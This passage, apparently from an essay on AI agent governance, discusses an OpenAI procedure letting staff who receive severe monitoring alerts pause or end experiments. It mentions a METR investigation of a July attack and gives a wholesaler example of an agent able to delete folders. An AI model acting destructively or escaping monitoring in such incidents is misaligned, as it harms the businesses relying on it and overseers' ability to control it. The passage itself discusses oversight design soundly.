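A named owner is more useful if the role comes with the power to act. OpenAI's new procedure gives some of that power to the staff who receive severe alerts from its monitoring system. They can end the experiment, and they should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The rule doesn't require them to understand the incident in that time, which would be unrealistic given that METR's team needed six days and about $400,000 worth of AI processing to understand the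 July attack. Someone who pauses a test because they don't understand it has done the job properly, provided that managers don't punish them for the delay.

At the wholesaler, naming the employee who asked for more server space as the agent's "owner" would achieve very little, because that employee couldn't order a backup or limit which folders the agent could delete. The manager who could do both would be a better choice.
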